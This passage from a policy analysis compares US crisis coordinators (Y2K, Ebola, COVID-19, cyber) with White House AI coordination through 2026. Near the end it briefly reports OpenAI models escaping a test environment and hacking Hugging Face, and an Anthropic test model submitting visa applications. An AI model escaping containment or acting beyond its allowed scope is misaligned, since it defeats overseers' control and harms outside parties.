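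By ONCD's count, agencies had completed 10 of the 11 initiatives due by the end of September 2023. In 2010, GAO found that agencies had fully carried out only two of the 24 recommendations in Obama's cyberspace review, more than a year after he received it. The difference is encouraging, but GAO made its own assessment of the earlier work, whereas the later figure came from ONCD's staff. Initiatives due within three months of the plan's release were also probably the easiest. One may have been finished before the plan came out, since it called for joint budget guidance that ONCD and OMB had already issued on 27 June.

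A list of completed initiatives also doesn't show that ONCD changed what agencies did. One initiative in the plan was for the Defense Department to update its cyber strategy, which it would probably have done anyway. Better evidence would be an agency moving up a deadline or taking on work it had refused, but GAO's account contains no such case.

GAO also complained that the plan measured work done rather than results. It suggested tracking, for example, the value of ransomware incidents reported to the Treasury, which came to $886 million in 2021. ONCD answered that GAO's suggested measures still counted outputs, and that measuring cybersecurity outcomes was an open research problem. ONCD had a point, since the reported total can rise just because victims report more incidents. According to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025), ONCD officials said in August 2025 that they would include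 outcome measures in the plan's 2026 update.

The plan made responsibilities clearer. GAO had found in 2020 that it was unclear which official was responsible for carrying out Trump's 2018 cyber strategy. In 2024 it judged that the new strategy and plan fully covered roles and coordination. But ONCD coordinated this work under the oversight of the NSC staff, who kept control of policy changes. ONCD could press the Justice Department to hire the cyber prosecutors the plan called for, but disputes over the policy itself belonged in a committee that someone else chaired.

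### Proposals to strengthen the director

In late 2024 the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a nonprofit group, proposed five changes. The White House would write a clearer mission for ONCD that separated the National Cyber Director's policy role from those of other senior cyber officials. Congress would make the director the government's lead public official on cybersecurity. Agencies would lend ONCD more experts. One of ONCD's senior officials would also serve as a senior director on the NSC staff, and the federal chief information security officer would report to the director while remaining at OMB.

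A lead spokesperson would help companies that don't know whom to call. Steve Kelly, who had worked on cyber policy at the FBI and the NSC, told Federal News Network that there were "a lot of chiefs" and that some should step back "about a half a notch" in public. But speaking for the government doesn't include deciding what it will say, so in the grid case a spokesperson would still have to wait for someone to settle the text of the warning.

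Giving one official jobs at both ONCD and the NSC looks more promising, since the similar arrangement with OMB worked. It would at least have let ONCD know about the ransomware summit before the invitations went out. But the official would still have two superiors, as Richard Clarke did in 2001, and might have to choose between them in the disputes the arrangement was meant to prevent. Inglis succeeded with OMB because he didn't try to take over the security officer's position, and the proposal to make that officer the national cyber director's subordinate by law might revive the fight he avoided.

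Costello wanted an executive order setting out how the director works with the rest of the government. He also proposed a formal "national cyber community", with a defined list of agencies and programmes for ONCD to oversee, but thought this was the least likely of his ideas to happen. Ma and Montgomery asked Trump to give ONCD formal authority to convene civilian agencies on cyber policy. Agencies already came to ONCD's monthly meetings, so the authority would matter mainly if it let the director convene their deputies without going through the NSC.

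Removing the rival official may not be enough to secure a coordinator's authority. In March 2025 Inglis and Costello both praised Trump's new team for planning its staff with ONCD in mind. They thought the NSC would deal with cyber as one part of broader national security questions, leaving ONCD room to lead on defence. Yet that October, Ma and Montgomery found that ONCD was good at convening agencies but still lacked the standing to enforce decisions. This was not a fair trial of the new arrangement, because ONCD had shrunk to about 35 people by March and had no confirmed director until August. The rivalry over AI in 2026 showed that a new competitor can come from a department as well as from the NSC.

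Unlike ONCD, other bodies can issue binding cybersecurity directives. Homeland Security can issue them to civilian agencies. In June 2026 Trump re-established a committee that can issue them for classified and military systems, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs National Security Memorandum to Strengthen Cybersecurity*.

### Reconciling regulations

A publicly traded bank generally has 36 hours to tell its main federal regulator about a serious cyberattack. It has four business days to tell investors after deciding that the attack is material to them. Different regulators wrote the two rules, with different definitions and starting points. Companies in several industries face more such rules, and during an attack the same few employees may have to satisfy all of them while repairing the network.

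ONCD was a natural place to reconcile the rules, but its own plan added to them by asking each industry's regulators to work out how they could set new cybersecurity requirements. ONCD could ask the regulators to use the same definitions but could not require it.

Ma and Montgomery think an executive order and a working group under ONCD would be enough. Costello disagrees because independent regulators, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, write many of the relevant rules, and he says only Congress can force them to take part. His argument weakened somewhat in February 2025, when Trump ordered independent regulators to submit significant rules to the White House for review. But the order gave that review power to OMB, so ONCD would have to work through OMB here too.

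Frazier wants Congress to give ONCD the power to stop conflicting rules, but some differences between rules are deliberate. A bank supervisor wants an early warning even if it turns out to be wrong, while investors need information they can rely on. A coordinator with a veto might remove such differences for the sake of uniformity, or give in to companies that want the weakest version everywhere. A narrower, safer power would let the coordinator require regulators to accept a common first report, after which each could ask for whatever else it needed. AI companies would benefit from the same rule if several agencies began to require reports on dangerous behaviour by models.

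### Who should run the response

Rob Knake, a former deputy national cyber director, argued in 2024 that ONCD should manage a cyber crisis day to day because it has the staff and clearer legal authority. A Lawfare article likewise argued that planning cyber defence operations would fit poorly in the NSC, which had struggled with operational roles and was capped at 200 staff.

The NSC has a good claim to the most serious cases, though. If a foreign government attacks the power grid, the president may want to respond with sanctions, diplomacy or military force, and ONCD has no role in directing any of these. Inglis himself thinks offensive operations belong with the NSC for this reason. An AI model could also cause harm outside cybersecurity, for example by helping someone design a pathogen, and a cyber office would know little about half of the problem. Knake pointed out another advantage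 of the NSC while warning about its effects: a new president can fill a post there on the first day, whereas the director has to wait for Senate confirmation.

An operating agency such as CISA has a different strength, because it employs the people who talk to the victims. Inglis observed that central officials can rarely control cyber operations in detail, since those closest to an attack know the most about it. Obama's directive reflects this by leaving the work to lead agencies. These include the FBI, Homeland Security and the office of the director of national intelligence, which provides intelligence support, according to Crowell & Moring's *Presidential Policy Directive Lays Groundwork for National Incident Response Plan*. But CISA could not credibly chair the meeting on whether to warn the utilities, because it is one of the two sides in that dispute.

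For advanced AI, it is probably best for the agencies to act, the NSC to settle disputes between them, and the coordinator to write the plan and run the exercises beforehand. The plan would need to name the chair. Kelly likewise said of cyberattacks that the roles have to be in writing so that nobody is confused about "who's running what when the time comes".

Australia's National Cyber Security Coordinator, a post created in 2023, works in the Department of Home Affairs, while the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, gives victims technical help. The Cyber Security Act 2024 puts the coordinator in charge of coordinating the government's response to significant incidents. Another law gives the home affairs minister the power to order a company to act in an emergency. This arrangement leaves less doubt about who is in charge than the American one did in 2021. The post is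 too new to judge firmly, and its first holder left after about four months.

The Australian law's most useful idea for AI is that, with some exceptions, officials may not use information a company volunteers to the coordinator during an incident to enforce regulations against that company. The United States has moved in the other direction. Ma and Montgomery report that Trump's administration eliminated the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had given companies a legal framework for sharing information with the government. Operators of critical infrastructure then scaled back their contacts with officials because they feared that sensitive data could become public.

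## Crisis coordinators with few formal powers

John Koskinen, who coordinated the federal response to the year-2000 computer bug, started in March 1998 with two professionals and one assistant (Government Executive, 1998). No statute created his post or gave him a say over any agency's budget, yet Congress and its auditors later praised the effort he led. Chris Inglis had a statute and dozens of staff, but he lost control of how his own strategy reached the president. Cases like Koskinen's are the best evidence that formal powers matter less than their advocates think.

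### Koskinen and the year-2000 bug

The Year 2000 bug arose because programmers had saved scarce memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. On 1 January 2000 a computer might read "00" as 1900 and, for example, treat a pensioner as not yet born. The Social Security Administration began working on the problem in 1989, but most agencies started much later. According to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), only 21% of the critical systems at the 24 major departments and agencies were ready in May 1997.

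Bill Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion in February 1998 through Executive Order 13073 (White House, *Year 2000 Conversion*, 1998). Its chair would be an assistant to the president, as Ridge later was, and would report to Clinton with the director of OMB at least quarterly. Agency heads had to give the Y2K bug their highest priority and, as far as the law allowed, provide the chair with information and staff on request. They also had to send council members with enough authority to commit the agency's resources. Koskinen told agency heads that he wanted people who could decide on the spot, because there was no time to check back with headquarters.

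Koskinen had an excellent reporting line and some useful decision rights, but he could not order an agency to repair a computer. He knew the agencies well from his three years as OMB's deputy director for management. By July 1998 he had met separately with the heads of 43 agencies, he said in the White House's *Press Briefing by John Koskinen* (1998). OMB sorted the major agencies into three tiers by progress, and Koskinen attended the monthly management meetings of the six in the bottom tier, which included the Pentagon.

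Koskinen mainly asked agencies to put off other computer work. The agency that ran Medicare delayed payment changes that Congress had ordered, because the programming would have interfered with the repairs. The Federal Aviation Administration postponed some upgrades. Agencies don't readily delay such projects, so these delays are fair evidence of his influence. But the head of the Internal Revenue Service asked Congress for a similar delay himself, and other managers may have reached the same conclusion without Koskinen.

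Agencies were also under pressure from Stephen Horn, a Republican congressman who had been publishing report cards on their progress since July 1996. When Koskinen started, Horn had just given five of the 24 agencies an F and six a D, according to Government Executive's *Y2K Czar Speaks Out* (1998). The overall grade was still a D that November, eight months into Koskinen's term. It rose to C-plus in February 1999 and to B-plus in the last report card (Nextgov, *Feds receive 'above average' grade on Y2K*, 1999). By December 1999, agencies reported that 99.9% of their critical systems were ready. The Energy Department told GAO that the grades had caught its senior managers' attention, but bad grades had not been enough in the two years before Koskinen arrived.

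Money arrived at about the time the grades began to improve. Koskinen said in May 1998 that his problems were "time and personnel", not finance. By July he was worried that a budget dispute in the House would leave agencies short on 1 October. In October Congress voted $3.35 billion in emergency funds. Agencies applied to OMB for the money, and Congress had 15 days to consider each request after OMB approved it. The Treasury later said it could not have fixed some critical systems without this money and the freedom to move its own funds.

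Koskinen therefore relied on other people's formal powers. OMB had ordered seven lagging agencies to shift money from new projects to repairs, according to Nextgov's *Council chair to be 'facilitator'* (1998). He also needed a statute to get companies to cooperate. Banks and telephone companies told him their lawyers feared antitrust charges if the companies shared information with competitors, and lawsuits if that information proved wrong. In October 1998 Congress passed a law that limited both risks. Afterwards, several large telecommunications companies offered to share what they knew with smaller ones.

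Koskinen also relied heavily on persuasion. In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020), he recalled inviting every state's year-2000 coordinator to a meeting with the National Governors Association. He expected any governor without a coordinator to appoint one quickly to avoid embarrassment. When the oil and gas industry feared that admitting it was only 40% ready would cause panic, he replied that the public would trust a bad number more than a good one, and would then believe the industry when it said it had finished.

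He had far more help on the night itself. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, estimates that 175 to 200 people staffed his information centre. A Pentagon ground station stopped processing data from intelligence satellites, and wind-shear alarms failed at eight sites for about two hours, but no serious disruption followed. The council closed at the end of March 2000.

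GAO concluded that strong, focused leadership had been pivotal. It relied partly on the agencies' own accounts, which it did not check, and it was judging an effort to which it had contributed more than 160 reports and testimonies.

### Was the bug ever dangerous?

John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had called the Y2K threat exaggerated before 2000, thinks most of the money spent preparing for it was wasted. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) pointed to Italy, whose official Y2K committee first met in February 1999. A British task force advised travellers to avoid the country, but almost nothing went wrong there. Small businesses that had done nothing to prepare also reopened without trouble.

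Quiggin argued that officials could have known this by mid-1999. The consulting firm Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as computers began to process dates in 2000. That implied about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. Since nobody had reported a critical system failing in 1999, the best forecast was that none would fail in 2000 either. He concluded that the sensible policy for most systems was to wait and repair whatever broke.

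The Senate committee admitted that the calm abroad had surprised it. It suggested that late starters had copied other countries' repairs, turned their clocks back as a temporary fix, or kept extra staff ready to work by hand. Quiggin replied that if copying worked so well, Australia could have done the same. The committee also reported evidence that helps the sceptics. Forecasters had expected 2% to 3% of the chips embedded in machinery to fail, but tests in late 1999 found a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

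Medicare claims provide a small sample of what the bug did to unrepaired computers. By mid-February 2000, Medicare's contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099 from 872 senders. Officials traced most of these claims to providers that had not upgraded their systems. For a single clinic, the bug was a nuisance that could be fixed after the claim came back. If the contractors' own computers had made the same mistake, many clinics could have gone unpaid at once. Quiggin accepts that some critical systems needed repair in advance, so his argument is stronger against the estimated $100 billion spent nationwide than against the federal government's $8.5 billion.

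Even if Quiggin is entirely right, Koskinen may have influenced agencies' plans, because agencies can change their plans for a bad reason. But the 99.9% figure shows only that agencies finished the repairs, not that all the repairs were necessary. Quiggin also noticed that officials had no reason to argue for less spending. Anyone who did would have taken the blame for a failure, while anyone who overspent could credit the spending when nothing happened. An AI coordinator would have the same incentive to support too much spending.

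### Klain and Ebola

Ebola broke out in West Africa in early 2014, and for months no single American official coordinated the response. The *Report of the Independent Panel* (2016), which reviewed the Ebola response of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), found that the National Security Council (NSC) had left coordination to HHS and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Once cases appeared in the United States, nobody had clear guidance on how to coordinate the foreign and domestic work. USAID spoke about operations in Africa, the State Department spoke about evacuating Americans, and HHS and the NSC staff both handled communications about domestic cases.

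On 17 October 2014 Barack Obama chose Ron Klain to coordinate the US response to Ebola. A visitor from Liberia had died of the disease in a Dallas hospital nine days earlier, and two of the nurses who treated him had caught it. Klain, a lawyer with no medical background, had been chief of staff to two vice presidents. He would report to both the homeland security adviser, Lisa Monaco, and the national security adviser, Susan Rice, according to the White House's *President Obama Names Ron Klain to Coordinate the U.S. Response to Ebola* (2014). Richard Clarke had a similar arrangement in 2001. Klain started on 22 October and left in February 2015.

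In November Obama asked Congress for about $6.2 billion in emergency funding, and in December it approved about $5.4 billion. Between the Dallas cases and early December, the number of American hospitals prepared to treat Ebola rose from three to 35. This required federal health officials, states and hospitals to cooperate, which a coordinator can help them do faster.

The panel, whose members included Thad Allen, the former Katrina and oil spill coordinator, credited Klain's appointment with bringing the agencies' efforts together and keeping the White House in charge of policy. The panel and its staff interviewed more than 200 people. But it was reviewing HHS rather than Klain's office, and it also found that HHS had failed to use its existing pandemic plans. If officials had followed those plans from the start, they might have needed Klain less.

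The administration's review of its own work is harder to use. A critic in The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, complained that Obama had not held a public review like the one George W. Bush ordered after Hurricane Katrina. The NSC's internal study covered 26 departments and agencies and produced 21 findings and recommendations. Christopher Kirchhoff, who led the study, wrote in Majalla that he had worked under Rice and Klain, so two of the people in charge of the response also oversaw its review.

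Ebola was already receding in Liberia, one of the three worst-hit countries, when Klain started. New cases there peaked in September and fell through October. Obama had announced the military mission to Liberia in September, and many of the treatment units that American troops built opened after the worst had passed. But in Sierra Leone, cases kept rising until late in the year. The final total of 28,616 infections was far below what the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had modelled, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Responding to Global Health Crises*. This gap doesn't measure Klain's effect, because the worst forecast assumed no extra help and no change in people's behaviour.

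Nobody caught Ebola inside the United States after Klain took over, but this proves little because it had only ever spread in one hospital there, and the CDC had tightened its rules on protective clothing two days before he started. Agencies also followed different policies. On 29 October the defense secretary ordered 21 days of isolation for troops returning from West Africa, which was stricter than the CDC's advice for civilians. Obama defended the difference, so it may not have been a defeat for Klain. The best case for Klain is that the confusion about who was in charge ended and the money arrived, but the evidence that he shortened the epidemic is weak.

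### Two coordinators for COVID-19

COVID-19 allows a comparison of informal coordinators under two presidents. Donald Trump's White House named Deborah Birx, a physician who ran the government's global AIDS programme, as its coronavirus response coordinator in February 2020. She reported to Vice President Mike Pence, who led the coronavirus task force. On his first day in office, Joe Biden gave the job by executive order to Jeff Zients, a business executive and former acting head of OMB, who reported directly to the president.

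Birx knew far more about infectious disease, and she worked during an emergency that nobody could ignore, with trillions of dollars in relief spending under way, but President Trump did not share her goals. He pressed to reopen the economy by Easter, and in August he brought in Scott Atlas, a radiologist who disagreed with her about testing people without symptoms. Birx later wrote that when White House aides cut advice from her weekly reports to governors, she put it back in less prominent places. A coordinator who has to hide her recommendations from colleagues has lost the right to clear documents, whatever her title. Birx also visited more than 40 states to make her case in person.

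Zients had a measurable goal of 100 million vaccine doses in Biden's first 100 days. The country reached it on 19 March 2021, about six weeks early. But the country was already giving close to a million doses a day when Biden took office, and Trump's administration had paid for much of the vaccine's development and supply. Biden's next target was at least one dose for 70% of adults by 4 July, and the country missed it by about three percentage points. By then the difficulty was persuading reluctant people, and White House coordination could do little about that.

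Birx had no vaccine to distribute until her last weeks in the job, so the comparison can't prove that presidential support made the difference. Meeting the target for doses also didn't mean the pandemic was under control. More Americans died of COVID-19 in 2021 than in 2020, partly because more contagious variants arrived.

### What the successful cases shared

| Coordinator | Deadline or emergency | Countable goal | Emergency money | President's aim |
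|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koskinen | 1 January 2000 | Critical systems ready | Seven months after he started | Same as the coordinator's |
| Klain | Cases in Dallas | Hospitals ready, new infections | Two months after he started | Same as the coordinator's |
| Birx | Pandemic | None agreed | Within weeks | Reopening the economy |
| Zients | Pandemic | Vaccine doses | Some before he started, more in March | Same as the coordinator's |

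Congress had not yet approved the emergency money when Koskinen and Klain began. The deadline or the emergency helped persuade Congress to approve it, and both men helped request it. Birx had the emergency and the money, so the other two conditions, a clear goal and the president's attention, look more important. Four cases can't establish a rule, but this pattern fits the experience of Kristine Gebbie, the AIDS czar, who had neither a clear goal nor much of Clinton's attention.

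These conditions partly substitute for formal powers. A deadline lets a coordinator ask for a decision today, and a public count shows which agency is late. A president who wants the result makes it risky for a cabinet secretary to refuse. Unlike a statute, all three can disappear while the problem remains. Tom Ridge also depended on a president's backing, but he still needed a law to move agencies out of their departments.

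### Deadlines for a risk without a date

Advanced AI risk has no fixed date like 1 January 2000. Koskinen saw the same difficulty with cybersecurity, which he said "will be with us forever" (Lee, 2010, *Y2K offers lessons for cybersecurity*). Experts also disagree about what would count as success. A year without a disaster might mean that the precautions worked or that no disaster was coming. After a quarter of a century, people still disagree about which was true of the year-2000 bug.

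The grid case looks more like Koskinen's problem than some other parts of AI risk do. Utilities have to patch known software flaws before many people can use the model that exploits them. Officials can list the utilities and count the repairs, and the AI company's planned release date is a real deadline. Koskinen said of the year-2000 work that "everybody had an interest in everybody else's success". This is broadly true of utilities that share a grid but much less true of AI developers, because a company that delays a dangerous model may lose customers to one that doesn't. An informal coordinator would therefore find it harder to persuade developers, and persuasion alone could not settle even the antitrust problem in the year-2000 work.

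For the rest, the government would have to set its own dates. The Super Intelligence Force already has a 120-day deadline. But a deadline may have no effect, as Clinton's 1998 directive on critical infrastructure shows. It set a goal of being able to protect the country's critical systems by May 2003. George W. Bush abolished the cyber coordinator's post that February, less than three months before the target.

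OMB's deadline of 31 March 1999 for repairing critical systems was also artificial, and it worked much better. Agencies reported 79% of those systems ready in February and 93% by June. They missed the deadline, but it fell nine months before the real one, which left them time to finish. Agencies reported a specific number every quarter, Horn graded them in public, and auditors checked some of their claims. The Pentagon's inspector general and internal auditors alone issued more than 200 reports.

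An AI coordinator could publish a similar schedule, with separate deadlines for three milestones. Every large utility would have a named contact for warnings about AI models, NSA and CISA would agree in writing on who decides whether to send a warning, and the two agencies would practise the process together. GAO or a congressional subcommittee could then grade the agencies on whether they met each deadline. A target for the number of models tested would be worse, because the testing centre could meet it by choosing easy tests. The number of tests is also a poor measure of influence, since CAISI's 40 evaluations did not give it much say over export controls.

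Milestones can provide a measurable goal, and public grades can make delay embarrassing, but neither can make a president care about the result, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. An informal AI coordinator would also have to keep a president's attention for much longer than the two years Koskinen needed or the four months Klain served. Missed deadlines therefore need a consequence that doesn't depend on the president noticing them. For example, if NSA and CISA missed the deadline for their agreement, the dispute could go automatically to the Principals Committee, with both drafts attached.

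## How the White House has coordinated AI policy since 2023

Congress has never created a post to coordinate policy on advanced AI. Since 2023, presidents have instead relied on a council, a part-time adviser, a chief of staff and a task force, while the treasury secretary and the National Cyber Director also claimed the coordinating role.

| Coordinator | Reporting line | Legal basis | Say over budgets | Staff and expertise | Decision rights |
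|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House AI Council, October 2023 to January 2025 | Its chair was a senior aide to Biden | Executive order | None, but OMB's director was a member | Few staff, one expert adviser | Called meetings, tracked deadlines |
| David Sacks, January 2025 to March 2026 | Trump | Appointment by Trump | None | Few staff, knew the industry | Shared the drafting of AI strategy |
| Susie Wiles, about March to November 2026 | Trump | None for AI | Informal | White House staff, no AI background | Managed the agencies' access to the president |
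| Sean Cairncross, August 2025 to November 2026 | Trump | Statute, for cybersecurity | Comment only | 85 posts, no technical background | Consulted under the June 2026 order |
| Scott Bessent, during 2026 | Trump | Statute, for the Treasury | The Treasury's own budget | A whole department, knew finance | Shared the design of the testing framework |
| Super Intelligence Force, from October 2026 | Trump and his chief of staff | Announcement and charter | None, but its chair sets the intelligence budget | Borrowed from members' agencies | Working groups, no new legal powers |

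### Biden's council

Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave agencies well over a hundred tasks on AI, most of them with deadlines. The order also created a White House AI Council to track the work, made up of more than twenty agency heads and senior aides, including OMB's director and the National Cyber Director. Its chair was Bruce Reed, a deputy chief of staff who had also worked for Biden during his vice presidency. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University scholar who had written books on hacking and AI, was the White House's special adviser on AI.

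Reed could reach the president easily, and the deadlines gave him a reason to call any agency he hadn't heard from. After a year, the White House reported that agencies had finished more than a hundred tasks, all on time. GAO checked thirteen early tasks, which involved managing AI and hiring people who understand it, and found all thirteen complete. Agencies had done far worse with Barack Obama's cyberspace review. But many of Biden's tasks called for a report or a guidance document, which an agency can deliver without changing much else.

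The council had no power over companies. Biden's order instead used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models share some safety test results with the government (Goldman 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). Commerce, a department with line authority, had to collect the results.

In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum, NSM-25, that assigned some of the roles in dispute in the grid case. It made Commerce's AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, the main government contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. NSA would run classified tests of the models' hacking skills, and the Energy Department would test for nuclear risks. The memorandum gave less guidance on what should happen after an alarming result, such as who decides whether to warn utilities.

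Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, which ended the council and the reporting requirement. The institute survived, but the administration removed "safety" from its name, and its first director left shortly after the inauguration. NSM-25 lasted until June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on its replacement called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened agencies that wanted to adopt AI. A president can cancel a memorandum as easily as an order, so NSM-25 probably lasted longer because it was less prominent or because agencies still found it useful.

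### David Sacks

Trump announced in December 2024 that Sacks, a venture capitalist, would be his "AI and crypto czar". His formal title was Special Advisor for AI & Crypto (White House, 2025). Sacks was a special government employee, a status meant for people who work for the government no more than 130 days a year, and he kept his role at his investment firm.

No statute created David Sacks's position as Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto. It did not require Senate confirmation, and it gave him no say over agencies' budgets. But Trump trusted him, and in January 2025 an executive order directed him, the president's science adviser and the national security adviser to write a plan for AI. The plan, published that July, recommended more than 90 actions, most of them intended to speed up AI development, build data centres and sell American AI abroad.

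Several decisions from this period match what Sacks wanted. He had publicly criticised a Biden rule that would have limited exports of AI chips to most countries, and Commerce dropped it in May 2025. In December Trump signed an order to challenge state AI laws. Congress had twice declined to override those laws, and some Republican governors objected to the order. Trump shared Sacks's aims, though, and might have made the same decisions without him. There is better evidence that Sacks changed the president's mind in an episode after Sacks left.

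Sacks stepped down in March 2026 and moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of mostly outside experts. Axios reported in June that Ryan Baasch of the White House National Economic Council was carrying on the work of Sacks and his colleague Sriram Krishnan, including their campaign against state AI laws.

### Susie Wiles

No one formally replaced Sacks. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, as the "undisputed AI wrangler" who for eight months organised the many departments and agencies working on AI.

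That description is hard to reconcile with Axios's June report, three or four months into this period, that Wiles had not typically been involved in day-to-day AI policy. She may have taken on more of the work over the summer. She may also have coordinated agencies without taking much interest in the details of policy, as many chiefs of staff do. Or her role may have looked larger in hindsight, after she left and nobody was doing it.

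A chief of staff has better access to the president than any czar. She largely controls his schedule and the papers he sees, and a cabinet secretary who ignores her call takes a risk. Wiles therefore did not need a statute to coordinate AI policy, but she had to fit it in alongside everything else the president did. As a political strategist, she also depended on others to tell her which technical warnings to take seriously.

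Wiles's influence was clearest when one of those people, Bessent, was worried about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to banks. She took his concerns seriously and helped to reopen contact between the White House and Anthropic, even though Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had openly disdained the company. The renewed contact did not end the Pentagon's own dispute with Anthropic.

### Two officials, one model

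Mythos should have been Cairncross's responsibility, since his legal duties covered emerging technology. Before his confirmation, he had promised senators in writing that he would remove barriers to sharing information between companies and the government.

But according to reports that Frazier collected, Bessent had an "outsize role" in the administration's response. Bessent pushed for an executive order. Cairncross reportedly opposed a more aggressive response, which puzzled Frazier because the draft order's provisions resembled what Cairncross had told the Senate he wanted. Cairncross may have thought the alarm was premature, or disliked that another department was driving the order. By June, he believed the Treasury had become too involved, according to Axios. A White House spokeswoman said the two men were working closely together.

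Bessent had advantages that had little to do with cybersecurity law. He sat in the cabinet and ran a department that deals with banks every day. He could also speak for the banking industry, which had a great deal to lose, while Cairncross's office represented no particular industry.

### An order withdrawn and an order signed

On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the White House was studying an order on how to evaluate advanced AI. He said future models would be released after they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". The administration had come into office opposing Biden's requirements, which were much milder than drug-style approval.

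The draft order that reached Trump later that month had two main parts. It provided for evaluating sufficiently capable models before release, and it directed agencies to send expertise and resources to organisations that such models put at particular risk. Trump pulled the order a few hours before the planned signing ceremony.

Sacks had reportedly talked the president out of the order, claiming to speak for people in the industry. According to Frazier, Sacks argued that AI companies were already working with the government before they released models, as Anthropic had done with Mythos and as others had agreed to do with CAISI. He also argued that the order might slow American companies when they were only narrowly ahead of China. Both arguments had some merit, and CAISI was already testing unreleased models without any legal power to demand them. But a company can leave a voluntary arrangement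 whenever it likes, and the strength of the argument about China depends on how long the tests would have delayed a release.

Neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew that Trump would postpone the order. An industry representative told Politico that the whole process was "a mess". Several people expected Cairncross to lead the next steps.

The delay was short. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the same day Frazier published an article describing the order as on the back burner. The order calls on companies to give the government early access to their models but rules out a mandatory licence. The signed version lacked some provisions the industry had opposed, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026).

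In less than four weeks, the administration went from comparing AI oversight with drug approval to adopting a voluntary scheme. Sacks probably contributed to the change, but it's hard to tell how much, because Hassett may have exaggerated what the drafters had in mind and companies were lobbying other officials too. Measuring Sacks's effect would require comparing the text Trump was about to sign with the text he signed, and asking the drafters who requested each change.

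### What the phone call could not do

Frazier and his colleague Alan Rozenshtein call this way of making policy "Governance by Phone Call". The episode does not prove that formal posts are worthless.

But the main loser in May was Bessent, who had both a formal post and excellent access. Cairncross and Sacks held similar views on the substance. Cairncross had reportedly been reluctant all along, so Sacks may have helped him. In August, weeks after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face, Cairncross still argued at a security conference that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours.

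Bessent also recovered most of what he had lost. He got an order that gave the Treasury lasting duties and Cairncross only a consulting role. This turned Bessent's influence over the drafting into written duties, so he didn't have to win the same argument again each month.

Personal access to the president is better suited to stopping an order than to carrying one out. Sacks needed one conversation to keep Trump from signing. To carry out an order, he would have needed people to write the technical standards, negotiate with NSA, and check in September whether the agencies had done what they promised. The order gives those jobs to agencies, and a former adviser who can call the president has no regular part in them.

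A notice rule could have given the officials in charge a fairer chance to defend the order in May. When someone asks the president to withdraw an order that agencies have already cleared, the White House could require an hour's notice to the coordinator and the department that proposed the order. Bessent could then have answered Sacks's two arguments before Trump decided. The president could ignore the rule, but a chief of staff who controls his schedule could usually enforce it. Trump might still have sided with Sacks, since he had his own reasons to avoid slowing the industry.

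### Commerce acts alone

Less than two weeks after Trump ruled out mandatory licences, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter that put export controls on Mythos and Fable. Axios judged that Lutnick had effectively created a licensing regime that could later apply to other companies.

Lutnick could do this because Congress has given Commerce authority over exports. His standing had recently been poor, with colleagues complaining that he went off message on television and did not fully understand his department's responsibilities. The letter restored his standing, and within days he was leading talks on access to advanced models on the sidelines of a G7 summit.

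The most forceful federal action on an AI model in 2026 therefore came from a line official, not a coordinator. Bessent and Wiles influenced the decision, but neither could have signed the letter. Afterwards the company had to deal with several parts of the government at once. Chris Fall, then head of CAISI, held technical meetings in Washington. Cairncross held his own meetings, including some with Anthropic's leaders, as Isenstadt and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

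### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In late September 2026 Trump hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House and said they had signed an accord on the development of AI. The accord is voluntary, and the companies would in effect police themselves. Trump has called it "morally binding".

A few days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force. He had recently ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence since August and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs the task force. He leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal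 personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

Trump told the group to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others. He did not specify what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

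On 15 October the group held its first official meeting and adopted a charter. This started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027. The group also asked PCAST for a report on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". Sacks joined PCAST in the spring, so he may get a formal say on the risks he told Trump in May not to regulate.

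*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the leaders divided the work. Clayton and Cairncross would run a working group on the company accord. Michael, one of the vice chairs, would build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The group's first case was a test model from Anthropic that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned all AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but no new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting.

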